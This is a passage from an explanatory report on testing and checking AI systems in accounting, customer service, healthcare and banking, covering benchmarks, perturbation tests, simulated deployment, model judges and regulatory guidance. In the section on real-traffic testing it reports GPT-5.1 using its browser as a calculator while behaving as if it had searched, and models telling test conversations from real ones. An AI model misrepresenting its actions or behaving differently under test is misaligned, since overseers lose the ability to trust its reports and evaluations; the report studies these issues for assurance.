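The closest 2026 counterpart to AccountingBench is APEX-Accounting, which Mercor, a company that sells data for training AI, built with the finance software company Ramp. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes the version released in July, which has 160 tasks set at ten fictional companies. More than 40 accounting professionals wrote the tasks, solved them and set an average of 13.7 grading criteria for each. In one task, the agent has to search a law firm's 90 files, check the costs the firm paid on behalf of clients and find any that the firm recorded in the wrong account.

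Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria on a typical attempt. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues report in the technical paper that no model fully solved more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight attempts, or more than 21.5% on at least one of the eight. For 58% of the tasks, none of the nine models produced a full solution in 72 combined attempts per task.

The 2.6% is less certain than it looks, because a language model graded the answers. The model agreed with expert graders 97% of the time on single criteria, but errors can add up when an agent has to meet all of them. If a task has 14 criteria and grading errors are independent, a perfect answer gets full marks only about 65% of the time (0.97¹⁴). A perfect agent would then get full marks eight times in a row on about 3% of the tasks. In practice, the grader probably repeats the same mistakes and makes few on clear answers,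 so a perfect agent would score far higher. Random grading errors also can't easily explain why 58% of the tasks had no full solution in 72 attempts, though faulty answer keys could explain some of these failures.

Some failed criteria are also trivial. In the law firm task, the sample grading gives credit for reporting two balances of $0.00 but none for reporting that the difference between them was $0.00.

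The more serious failures involved reasoning. Mercor and its experts classified 79.2% of Fable 5's failures as reasoning failures, and 59.1% of those of Muse Spark 1.1, which came second. For example, a model might notice a discrepancy early on and then leave it out of the final entry, which better search tools wouldn't fix.

Scores have since risen. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* lists a top score of 71.5%, but part of the increase may come from changes to the test, which now has 100 tasks instead of 160 and different limits on how much work an agent can do. Mercor still finds that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

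Each APEX-Accounting task covers the end of a single month, so the benchmark can't show whether newer models would avoid the growing errors in AccountingBench. Mercor (2026) notes that it also leaves out audits, the combined accounts of company groups, external reporting and how agents respond when they need clarification. The last omission matters because a model should ask for clarification when it can't explain a gap in the bank balance.

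Companies that sell accounting software publish higher scores on shorter tasks. On the 101 tasks in DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 80.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 78.2%, a difference of two tasks. *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (Myung, 2026) reports that Grok 4.5 led 42 models with 84.2% in an earlier round. Models have also become better at classifying transactions. Public Accountant cites a 2025 test by Digits in which none of 19 general-purpose models classified more than 70% of transactions correctly. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that the leading models have since outperformed outsourced accountants on 2,000 transactions. Digits' own product competes with both the models and the accountants, so the company has little reason to exaggerate how well either performs.

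These results are a good reason to let a model propose entries that an accountant then reviews. Public Accountant also describes a Stanford and MIT study in which accountants with AI-enabled bookkeeping tools closed the month 7.5 days sooner, with no drop in the quality of the books. In AccountingBench, by contrast, nobody corrected the January books before the model started on February.

### Reading a figure from published accounts

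Investors and analysts also use models to find figures in accounts that a company has already published. An answer can be wrong even if the number appears in the document. Suppose a company publishes these results, in thousands of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,210 | 3,980 |
| Net profit (loss) | (312) | 145 |
| Adjusted profit | 95 | 210 |

Accountants use brackets for negative numbers, so the company lost $312,000 in 2025. A model could get this wrong in at least four ways:

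| Answer | Mistake |
|---|---|
| A profit of $145,000 | Wrong period: this is the result for 2024 |
| A loss of $312 | Wrong unit: the table is in thousands |
| A profit of $312,000 | Wrong sign: the model ignored the brackets |
| A profit of $95,000 | Adjusted figure: the company left out $407,000 of costs that it considers unusual |

A program that only checked whether the digits appear in the accounts would accept all four answers. The adjusted profit is probably the hardest to catch, because it has the right year, unit and sign, and companies often put it at the top of their press releases.

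Models used to answer questions about company accounts very poorly. In FinanceBench, a 2023 test, GPT-4 Turbo with a document search system answered 81% of the questions wrongly or not at all. *FinAuditing* (Thrift, 2026) describes a harder test that uses the structured data US companies file with their accounts. In this format, XBRL, each figure has a label for its meaning, period and unit. The test has 1,102 items from 218 filings and is based on a standard catalogue of filing errors. The models scored under 14%, although some of the zero scores are doubtful. They had to find inconsistencies across a whole filing, which is much harder than looking up one figure, so the low scores don't measure how often a model would pick the wrong year.

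Software can use the labels to check a model's answer against the figure for the right company, year and unit, and reject the answer if they differ. This works less well for adjusted profits, which companies usually report outside the labelled statements.

A model may also answer from memory. Old accounts of well-known companies are widely available online, so a model could give the right revenue without reading the document. A perturbation test can check for this. Testers could change the revenue in the table from 4,210 to 4,870, adjust every total that depends on it and ask again. A model that still answered 4,210 would be relying on memory. If they changed only the company's name, the answer should stay the same. Companies sometimes create a similar test when they correct last year's revenue in this year's accounts, because a model that relies on memory may give the old figure. APEX-Accounting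 avoids the problem by using fictional companies, whose figures aren't in any old filing.

### Which errors matter to investors

Accountants try to remove material errors from published accounts, not every error. An error is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Many accountants start with a rule of thumb, such as 5% of profit before tax, and then look at the circumstances.

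If the bakery's correct profit is $100,000, misclassifying the oven reduces its reported profit by 9%, which is probably material. At a chain with a profit of $3 million, the same error is only 0.3% of profit. Small errors can still matter if they turn a profit into a loss or hide a broken promise to a lender. If the bakery's bank required a profit of at least $95,000, the error would make the bakery appear to have broken the terms of its loan.

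Small errors can also add up when one model keeps the books for all 40 of the chain's branches. If it misclassifies an oven at each branch, reported profit falls by $360,000, or 12%. Forty bookkeepers would be unlikely to make the same mistake in the same month. A reviewer who finds one such error should therefore check the same kind of payment at every branch, even if the first error is too small to matter on its own.

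### How often errors get out

Outsiders can't inspect a company's ledger, so most of the available figures come from surveys. Software companies with a commercial interest in the results paid for the two main surveys in 2026.

*One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), from the financial reporting software vendor Workiva, reports a survey of 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 senior executives. Of the executives, 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. These errors could include a wrong sentence in a board paper as well as a wrong profit in an annual report, so 26% is not the share of companies with errors in their accounts. The figure also leaves out errors that no audit found.

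The survey, which FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* dates to May, also asked about confidence in AI output that appears in an annual report without human review. Gaetano's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (2026) reports that 45% of executives were very confident and 39% somewhat confident. Among practitioners, who are closer to the work, the combined figure was 76%, compared with 84% for executives. The 367 investors surveyed were warier, with 89% concerned about the accuracy of AI-generated information in company disclosures and 47% saying they actively looked for errors.

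In a September survey by Macabacus, which sells software for creating and checking financial models, 62% of respondents believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Randall (2026) reports this figure in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, but the headline overstates the result because the survey counted people rather than firms and included errors that never left the firm. Macabacus' press release, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026), also overstates it by mentioning only clients in the title. The company surveyed its 75,000 users, but the release doesn't give the number who replied.

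Many of the 62% were guessing. Randall writes that 46% of them chose "probably, but no one noticed". That would be about 29% of all respondents, leaving 33% with a firmer belief. If the 46% is a share of all respondents, only 16% had a firmer belief. Either way, the survey is better evidence of how little finance staff trust their checks than of how many errors got past them. Senior staff seem more sceptical. AI had made 43% of analysts and associates more confident in their models and presentations, but only 29% of vice presidents and directors.

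A company that finds a material error in its published accounts has to restate them, which means publishing corrected figures. No company is publicly known to have restated audited accounts because of a language model's error.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such errors are rare. Companies often discover an error a year or more after publishing it, so a mistake that a model made in 2025 may still be undiscovered. A company can also attribute a restatement to a misclassified expense without mentioning what software classified it, so investors may never learn that a language model made the error.

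## Testing a system and checking its output

To catch errors like these, a company can test the model before deploying it and check individual answers before sending or publishing them.

### Changing one thing in a question

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that borrows three kinds of test from software engineering. One consists of simple questions that any competent system should get right. The other two are perturbation tests, which alter the input and check whether the answer changes only when it should.

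Suppose an airline refunds the whole fare if a customer cancels at least 14 days before departure, half of it from 13 to 3 days before, and nothing after that. Its testers could write one test of each kind:

| Kind of test | Message to the chatbot | The chatbot passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum ability | "I paid $300 for a flight to Oslo that leaves in 20 days. What do I get back if I cancel today?" | It says $300 |
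| No change expected | The same message, with "Lisbon" instead of "Oslo" | The refund stays the same |
| Change expected in a known direction | The same message, with "5 days" instead of "20 days" | The refund goes down |

Only the test of minimum ability requires testers to know the right answer. The other two tests each compare a pair of replies, so testers can run them on thousands of real messages that nobody has labeled with a right answer. All three are necessary, because a chatbot that offered everyone $300 would pass the first two, and one that refused every refund request would pass the second.

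Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test programs that label a text as positive, negative or neutral. Commercial programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon mislabeled at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Replacing one place name with another changed the Google program's label 20.8% of the time. RoBERTa, a research model that scored 94.8% on a standard test, mislabeled 54.8% of items such as "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." In a separate trial, people who used CheckList found almost three times as many faults as people who didn't.

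Those programs are long out of date, but the method is still useful. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts the same kinds of perturbation to large language models. Because a chatbot's exact words vary, testers have to compare the refunds it offers instead. The refunds may also vary between runs, so testers should send some identical messages twice. If 4% of the identical pairs get different refunds, then seeing different refunds in 5% of the pairs with different cities is little evidence that the city affects the refund.

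A perturbation test covers only the changes that testers think of. If they change only the city in a customer's message, they will not discover whether the chatbot gives worse answers to customers who mention a funeral.

### Test questions from real traffic

Testing on a random sample of real messages depends less on the testers' imagination. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI builds such a test. The team takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user message and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team uses the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and later compares the forecast with the actual rate.

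The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. For the types of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the new method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. The method was less successful at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as in the previous model.

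The method's main attraction is that it can find problems nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 had begun to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI later found that an automated review of the sampled replies would have revealed this before release. However, this is only one example, and the fault was fairly common. The method also forecast that GPT-5.4 would do the same thing in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the rate in use was 35.2 per 100,000. The researchers attribute the gap mostly to differences between their test setup and the live service.

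Real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as a test. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for the simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

An airline could do the same with last month's chats, but a new service has no past traffic. When Williams and colleagues substituted a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Old chats also can't include questions about a fare the airline has just introduced.

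### Simulated customers

When a company tests a customer service agent by replaying an old conversation, the customer can't react to the agent's new reply. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank therefore has language models play the customers. The agent's tools return made-up results, so the tests can't cancel a real customer's card.

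The researchers compared 1,000 simulated conversations with 4,000 real ones, divided equally among four versions of an agent that handled card deliveries. Customers wrote no more than 50 words in total in 89% of real conversations but only 22% of simulated ones. Staff who knew the service well could tell real conversations from simulated ones in 77 of 100 cases.

The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. Alcobaça and colleagues call the correlation of 0.74 between simulated and real scores high. But with only four versions, unrelated scores would have a correlation of 0.74 or higher about 13% of the time.

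Even a rough simulation can catch serious faults before customers encounter them. Nubank ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations to compare 29 configurations of a later agent. The model it chose did well on most measures but failed 35.2% of checks on how it retrieved information, compared with 2.4% for the model already in use. The team reduced these failures by revising the prompt before the live trial. In the trial, the share of sessions that customers finished without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction hardly changed. Neither figure measures whether the answers were correct, and customers may not notice a wrong answer at the time. Jake Moffatt, for example, had no reason to be dissatisfied with Air Canada's chatbot until the airline refused the refund.

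### Silent running beside staff

In silent running, also called shadow deployment, a system answers real cases but nobody acts on its answers. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (Ke, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test at Singapore General Hospital. PEACH used 35 of the hospital's protocols to answer questions about preparing patients for surgery. Five nurses and five junior doctors made each decision as usual before asking the chatbot, so its answer couldn't influence theirs.

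PEACH answered 78 of 80 questions correctly. When the team asked each question twice more, PEACH got 75 right all three times. It got one question wrong every time, telling staff to stop the diabetes drug empagliflozin one day before surgery instead of three. The protocol gave the three-day rule for the whole class of drugs but named only a related drug, dapagliflozin, as an example. After the team added empagliflozin to the text, PEACH answered correctly all three times.

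Ke and colleagues report that the corrected system got 235 of 240 answers right, which they found to be significantly better than 95%. This overstates the evidence, because the 240 answers came from only 80 questions and the improvement came from fixing one question and asking it again. If only the original 80 answers are counted, a chatbot with a true accuracy of 95% would do at least as well about 23% of the time.

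Silent running is good at revealing unexpected inputs and technical problems, but difficult cases may be too rare to appear in a short trial. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* recommends adding questions where medical guidelines are uncertain. There is also little agreement on how to run such trials, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for them in healthcare. Silent running also can't show how customers would have responded to a chatbot's replies.

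### Launching in stages

The British government's Government Digital Service launched GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about public services, in several steps:

| Stage | People | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on the web | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| Four-week pilot in the GOV.UK app | 641 | 2,670 |
| Unadvertised launch in the app, from 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 by mid-May | More than 15,000 by mid-May |
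| Official launch, 14 May 2026 | Any of the app's 563,000 registered users who opt in | – |

The pilot figures come from *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026), and those for the unadvertised launch come from *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026). *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) gives the number of registered users. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% before the unadvertised launch. The assessors were strict, and many answers they marked as inaccurate dealt with only part of a question. Still, the government released the system knowing that about one answer in ten fell short of its standard. The 90% figure isn't enough to judge whether that decision was reasonable, because it counts a missing detail the same as a wrong tax deadline.

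A small launch limits how many people an error can harm, but it works as a test only if a bad result would stop the next stage. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) therefore recommends setting the stopping criteria in advance. For example, an airline might decide to withdraw its chatbot if staff find more than two wrong refunds in the first 1,000 conversations. Approval also shouldn't last indefinitely, and *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises organisations to consider retesting a system whenever they change its model, prompts, tools or documents.

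### How many clean tests are enough

During the GOV.UK Chat pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the system into an inappropriate or harmful answer, and all of them failed. This does not prove that the next attempt will fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that all n of them fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

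p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30. For the 508 attempts, the bound is about 0.6%, or one success in 170.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
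| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 clean tests. If one of the 3,000 fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the company needs about 4,700 tests in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. Even large tests are likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

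The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the markers recognise every failure. If testers write 100 messages and reword each one 30 times, they have 3,000 tests, but these may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, for which the bound is 3%. If the markers miss a fifth of failures, the company needs 3,750 clean tests instead of 3,000 to get the same bound.

Most importantly, the tests must resemble actual use. Suppose 5% of an airline's customers have two bookings, and its chatbot gives a tenth of them the wrong refund but makes no other mistakes. The chatbot's overall failure rate is 0.5%. If all 3,000 test messages come from customers with one booking, it will pass every test, and the airline will conclude that the rate is below 0.1%. More tests of the same kind would only make the airline more confident in the wrong figure. The 508 attempts on GOV.UK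 Chat have a similar weakness, since later attackers may try tricks that nobody used in the pilots.

### Checking each answer against its source

Ordinary software is often the best way to check numbers before output is released. For example, a program can calculate a refund from the booking record and block any reply that offers a different amount. For written claims, companies increasingly use a model judge, a language model that grades or checks another model's output. The judge splits an answer into separate claims, looks for the relevant passage in the source for each one, and decides whether the passage supports it. This procedure doesn't catch omissions, such as a drug allergy left out of a summary, because they leave no claim to check. To find omissions, the judge has to start from the source or from a list of what the summary must contain.

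GOV.UK Chat screens both the question and the finished answer, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Users have to wait while the chatbot writes and checks the whole answer, which takes 10.7 seconds on average. Its developers would like to show the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest, but they would first have to redesign some of the checks.

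Even a fairly accurate judge raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a system produces 10,000 answers, of which 2% are wrong, and the judge flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. It would then flag 160 wrong answers and 490 correct ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

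Only 160 of the 650 flags, or about 25%, are right. Of the 9,350 answers that pass, 40, or about 0.4%, are still wrong. The judge cuts the error rate among answers sent without review to about a fifth of what it was, but someone has to handle the 650 flagged answers. If the system improves until only 0.5% of its answers are wrong, only 7% of the same judge's flags will be right.

A judge's overall accuracy is almost useless here. The judge in the example is right about 95% of the time, but a program that passed every answer would be right 98% of the time.

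### How reliable model judges are

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five judges check the same AI-written research answers. The share of citations judged not to support the text ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the judge. Much of the difference came from strict judges rejecting good citations. On 208 claims labelled by people, a judge based on GPT-4o caught 92% of the unsupported claims but also rejected 54% of the supported ones. A small specialised model rejected only 10% of the supported claims but caught just 54% of the unsupported ones.

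The judges also flagged different citations. In a comparison of three judges on 300 sentences, one judge accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged.

Goo and colleagues propose a way to make a judge's catch rate more predictable. They collect citations that people have labelled as unsupported, have the judge score how well supported each one appears, and set a threshold that catches 90% of them. The threshold should catch about 90% of new errors, as long as they are as easy to spot as the labelled ones. When the researchers set the threshold using passages taken from elsewhere in the same paper, it caught only 37% of a harder set of errors, in which the cited passage was more closely related to the claim but didn't support it. Real mistakes are often of this harder kind, like KPMG's citation of a genuine article about UBS. Setting the threshold on harder examples solves the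 problem, but the judge then also flags more good citations.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) lists other known biases of judges: preferences for longer answers, for answers in a particular position and for the judge's own output. The team at Nubank therefore doesn't trust a judge until human experts reach a minimum level of agreement with each other on the same criteria. A judge can't learn reliably from experts who disagree about what counts as an error.

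Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when errors are rare, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each flag 2% of answers at random, they will agree about 96.1% of the time, mostly on answers that neither flags. An observed agreement of 97% therefore gives a kappa of only about 0.23. Gupta and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as high.

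### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A company can let a system act only when it is likely to be right, instead of judging its finished answers. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company T-Tech did this in its customer support. T-Tech first recorded how employees handled requests and trained a model on the records. The model then suggested each step, and employees accepted or corrected the important ones. T-Tech trained a second model on those decisions to predict whether a suggestion was correct. The system now takes an important step on its own only if the second model's score is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the conversation to an employee.

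In a live trial with about 15,000 customers in each group, the system completed 45% of sessions without an employee. Average staff time per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds. Employees who graded the results without knowing how each case had been handled found no significant difference in correctness. These grades are better evidence than Nubank's satisfaction scores because they measure whether problems were solved correctly, but they could have missed a small drop in quality.

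The second model learned what employees accept, which isn't always correct. If employees routinely approved certain refunds by mistake, the model would learn to approve them too.

### When reviewers accept too much

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. T-Tech's employees accepted 87% of the model's suggested clicks on buttons and other controls, but only 51% of its suggested messages to customers. These rates can't measure automation bias, because a high acceptance rate could result from good suggestions or careless reviewing. Rejections are also ambiguous, because 37.2% of them reflected an employee's preference or an optional step rather than a clear mistake.

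*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a similar problem with a hospital tool that recommends which surgical patients should also receive care from another medical team. The tool handled 6,193 cases, but doctors gave feedback on only 1,077 (17%). In those cases, it identified 94% of the patients whose doctors said they needed shared care. The doctors could have known what the tool recommended, so they may sometimes have agreed out of deference to it.

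Planting known errors is a better way to measure how carefully people check. In the experiment on AI-drafted patient notes, doctors caught at most about a third of the planted errors. Suppose the employees who review the 650 flagged answers in the earlier example also catch a third of the 160 real errors among them. About 147 of the 200 errors would still reach customers, which is 1.5% of all answers instead of 2%. A flag should make reviewers more alert than those doctors were, but reviewers may also start to ignore flags if three in four are false alarms.

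Companies can plant a few errors in the normal review queue and track how many their staff catch. They can also have reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer, as the staff did in Singapore. Deciding first prevents automation bias but removes most of the time the system saves, so it makes more sense for a random sample than for every case.

### Finding a shortcut nobody suspected

Perturbation tests can show that a model relies on a shortcut, but only if a tester suspects the relevant feature and varies it. Simulated customers are not much better at finding unsuspected shortcuts, because their instructions and the model playing them largely determine what they do. Automated searches such as *UNMASK*, described earlier, can suggest features that people would miss, but they test only the patterns that a model proposes.

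Sampling real traffic, running the system without showing users its answers, and launching in stages can reveal an unsuspected shortcut because testers don't choose the messages. This works only if the shortcut causes errors often enough to appear and reviewers catch them. A model judge may miss these errors if it learned the same shortcut. Human reviewers are less likely to share the shortcut, but they may accept a plausible answer without checking it.

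These methods find errors but don't explain them, so a company also needs perturbation tests. Suppose an airline checks a random sample of chats and finds that most of the wrong refunds went to customers who mentioned a funeral, although its refund rules don't depend on the reason for travel. Testers can replace "funeral" with "wedding" in those messages and change nothing else. If the refunds become correct, the chatbot was reacting to the word or the subject. If they don't, the cause is probably something else those customers had in common, such as booking at short notice.

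Some shortcuts barely affect the answers, so someone also has to examine what the agent did. Examples include the needless web searches in *Spurious Tool Use* and GPT-5.1's use of its browser as a calculator.

### Arguing that a system is good enough

Somebody has to decide whether the test results justify using the system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. Safety cases are one form of assurance, as are the tests and reviews that supply their evidence.

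A safety case for the airline's chatbot might start with the claim that it is acceptable for refund questions about single bookings, because it gives customers a wrong amount in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The airline would then support this with narrower claims. The results in this sketch are invented:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot states the right refund | Staff found no errors in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations from last month | A change in the refund rules |
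| Software blocks wrong amounts | It blocked 99 of 100 planted errors | Mistakes in the booking records |
| Customers with other questions reach an employee | The chatbot passed on 290 of 300 such questions in silent running | A new type of ticket |
| Staff can switch the chatbot off quickly | A drill took ten minutes | Nobody on duty at night |

The argument also has to account for how its claims depend on each other. If the chatbot and the software that checks it use the same outdated refund rules, the software will approve the refunds that the chatbot gets wrong, and multiplying their failure rates will understate the risk. The evidence must cover the stated use, because evidence about single bookings doesn't show that the system handles bereavement fares reliably.

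Critics object, with reason, that people who write a safety case usually want the system approved and can choose evidence to fit that conclusion. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people responsible for it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as a paperwork exercise.

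Defenders of safety cases reply that a company without one makes the same decision, but with its assumptions hidden. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, though he proposed calling them "risk cases" to focus attention on what could go wrong. The defence is reasonable if an independent reviewer can see both the failed and the successful tests, and if the company sets its pass marks before it has the results. Otherwise, a safety case may do little more than make a decision look careful. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 show why the order matters. The team fixed them before looking at the results, so it couldn't adjust the one that was wrong by a factor of 21.

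## What regulators ask for before a system is used

Most companies can launch a chatbot or drafting tool without showing a safety case, or even a test result, to anyone outside the company. Banks in the United States are a partial exception, because their supervisors publish advice on how to check the statistical models that banks have long used, for example to estimate how many borrowers will default.

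### Four steps for checking a bank's model

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, set the pattern for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Suppose a bank has a model that predicts defaults on 10,000 car loans. Under SR 11-7, the bank should:

1. List the model in an inventory of all its models, including those in development and those it recently retired.
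2. Have it validated by people who neither built it nor use it and who have no stake in the verdict. They examine its design, its data and the evidence for its method.
3. Compare its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted 200 defaults and 260 borrowers defaulted, chance is a poor explanation. Either the model is wrong or something like a recession has hit many borrowers at once.
4. Keep monitoring it as customers and products change, and review it at least once a year.

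The same steps applied to models banks bought from vendors. The validators also needed enough influence to get a faulty model changed, because managers could otherwise ignore their criticism.

It was never clear how far SR 11-7 covered language models. The guidance defined a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", which is a poor fit for a chatbot that writes sentences. Under a footnote, banks were also expected to control more qualitative methods rigorously, but it gave no details on how.

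### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A footnote excludes generative AI (which includes language models) and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank has to use its general risk management to decide which controls suit these tools.

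For the older kinds of model, the four steps survive in a softer form:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Common industry practice |
| Validators | Generally people with no part in building or using the model | The rigour of the review matters more than how the bank organises it |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
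| Vendors' models | Same validation as the bank's own | Validation is still important, though vendors may withhold code and data |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance may also be more binding than its name implies. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the Government Accountability Office concluded that SR 11-7, also issued as guidance, was a rule.

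Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, so far mainly to gather facts. On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", the government's new name for AI. The framework explicitly covers customer service and suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. By that standard, a basic rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

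Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the OCC's framework sets no new requirements for banks. Most of the framework describes what a bank "may" do, so a bank can use it to predict an examiner's questions but not to learn which answers are good enough.

### A chatbot and a drafting tool in the same four steps

A bank might use a vendor's language model in a chatbot that answers customers' questions about fees and disputed payments, and in a tool that turns loan figures into draft commentary for a quarterly report. SR 26-2 covers neither use, but its steps are still a sensible place to start, and the OCC's framework suggests that some of them may be instructive for generative AI.

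Even the inventory is more complicated than for the car loan model. The chatbot's answers depend on the vendor's model, the bank's prompt, the fee list and any tools the chatbot can use, so the bank should list all of these together and update the entry when any of them changes. It should also record that both systems use the same vendor's model, because one fault could affect both. SR 26-2 recommends looking at such shared dependence. The inventory will also miss an employee's use of a public chatbot to draft a paragraph from pasted loan figures.

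#### Hidden training data

A validator of the car loan model can ask which borrowers were in its data and whether they resemble today's customers. Language model vendors rarely disclose their training data in enough detail to answer such questions, so the bank can't check whether the model learned from outdated fee rules. It also can't search the data for sentence patterns that might have become shortcuts, as researchers could with the open model OLMo-2.

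SR 26-2 accepts that vendors may keep such details secret, and for some models it suggests comparison with other models instead of a full review of the theory. The bank could run two vendors' models on the same questions and have staff examine the answers that differ. This is useful but weaker than a full review, because both vendors probably trained on much of the same internet text and their models may make the same mistake.

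#### Open-ended answers

The bank can compare the car loan model's predictions with the true numbers when it learns them later. It doesn't later receive a correct answer to compare with a chatbot's reply, so it has to mark a random sample of conversations for errors and compare the error rate with a limit it set in advance. As with summaries of patients' records, the error rate depends partly on what the markers count as an error.

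The drafting tool is harder to assess. Software can compare each figure in the draft with the ledger, but no later event will confirm a sentence such as "losses rose mainly because of weaker demand for offices". The software also has nothing to compare if the draft leaves out a large borrower who has stopped paying. The bank could ask an accountant to write the same commentary without seeing the draft, and then look for points that appear in only one of the two versions.

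The bank publishes only four reports a year, so this would take a long time to produce much evidence. Testing the tool on the last twenty quarters would be quicker, but those reports are already public, and the vendor's model may have trained on them. A good result could then come partly from memorization.

#### Updates without notice

A bank decides when to change its own car loan model, but a vendor can replace a language model while keeping its name. If that happens, tests from January are weak evidence about the model customers use in March, and an annual review could come many months too late.

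The bank can ask for a contract that fixes the version or guarantees notice of changes. It can also send the chatbot the same 300 questions every night. If the questions are a fair sample of what customers ask, the first night's run will very probably catch a new version that gets 1% of answers wrong, but has only a 26% chance of catching one that gets 0.1% wrong. Repeating the questions on later nights helps little if the new version makes its mistakes on other questions.

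### The EU AI Act

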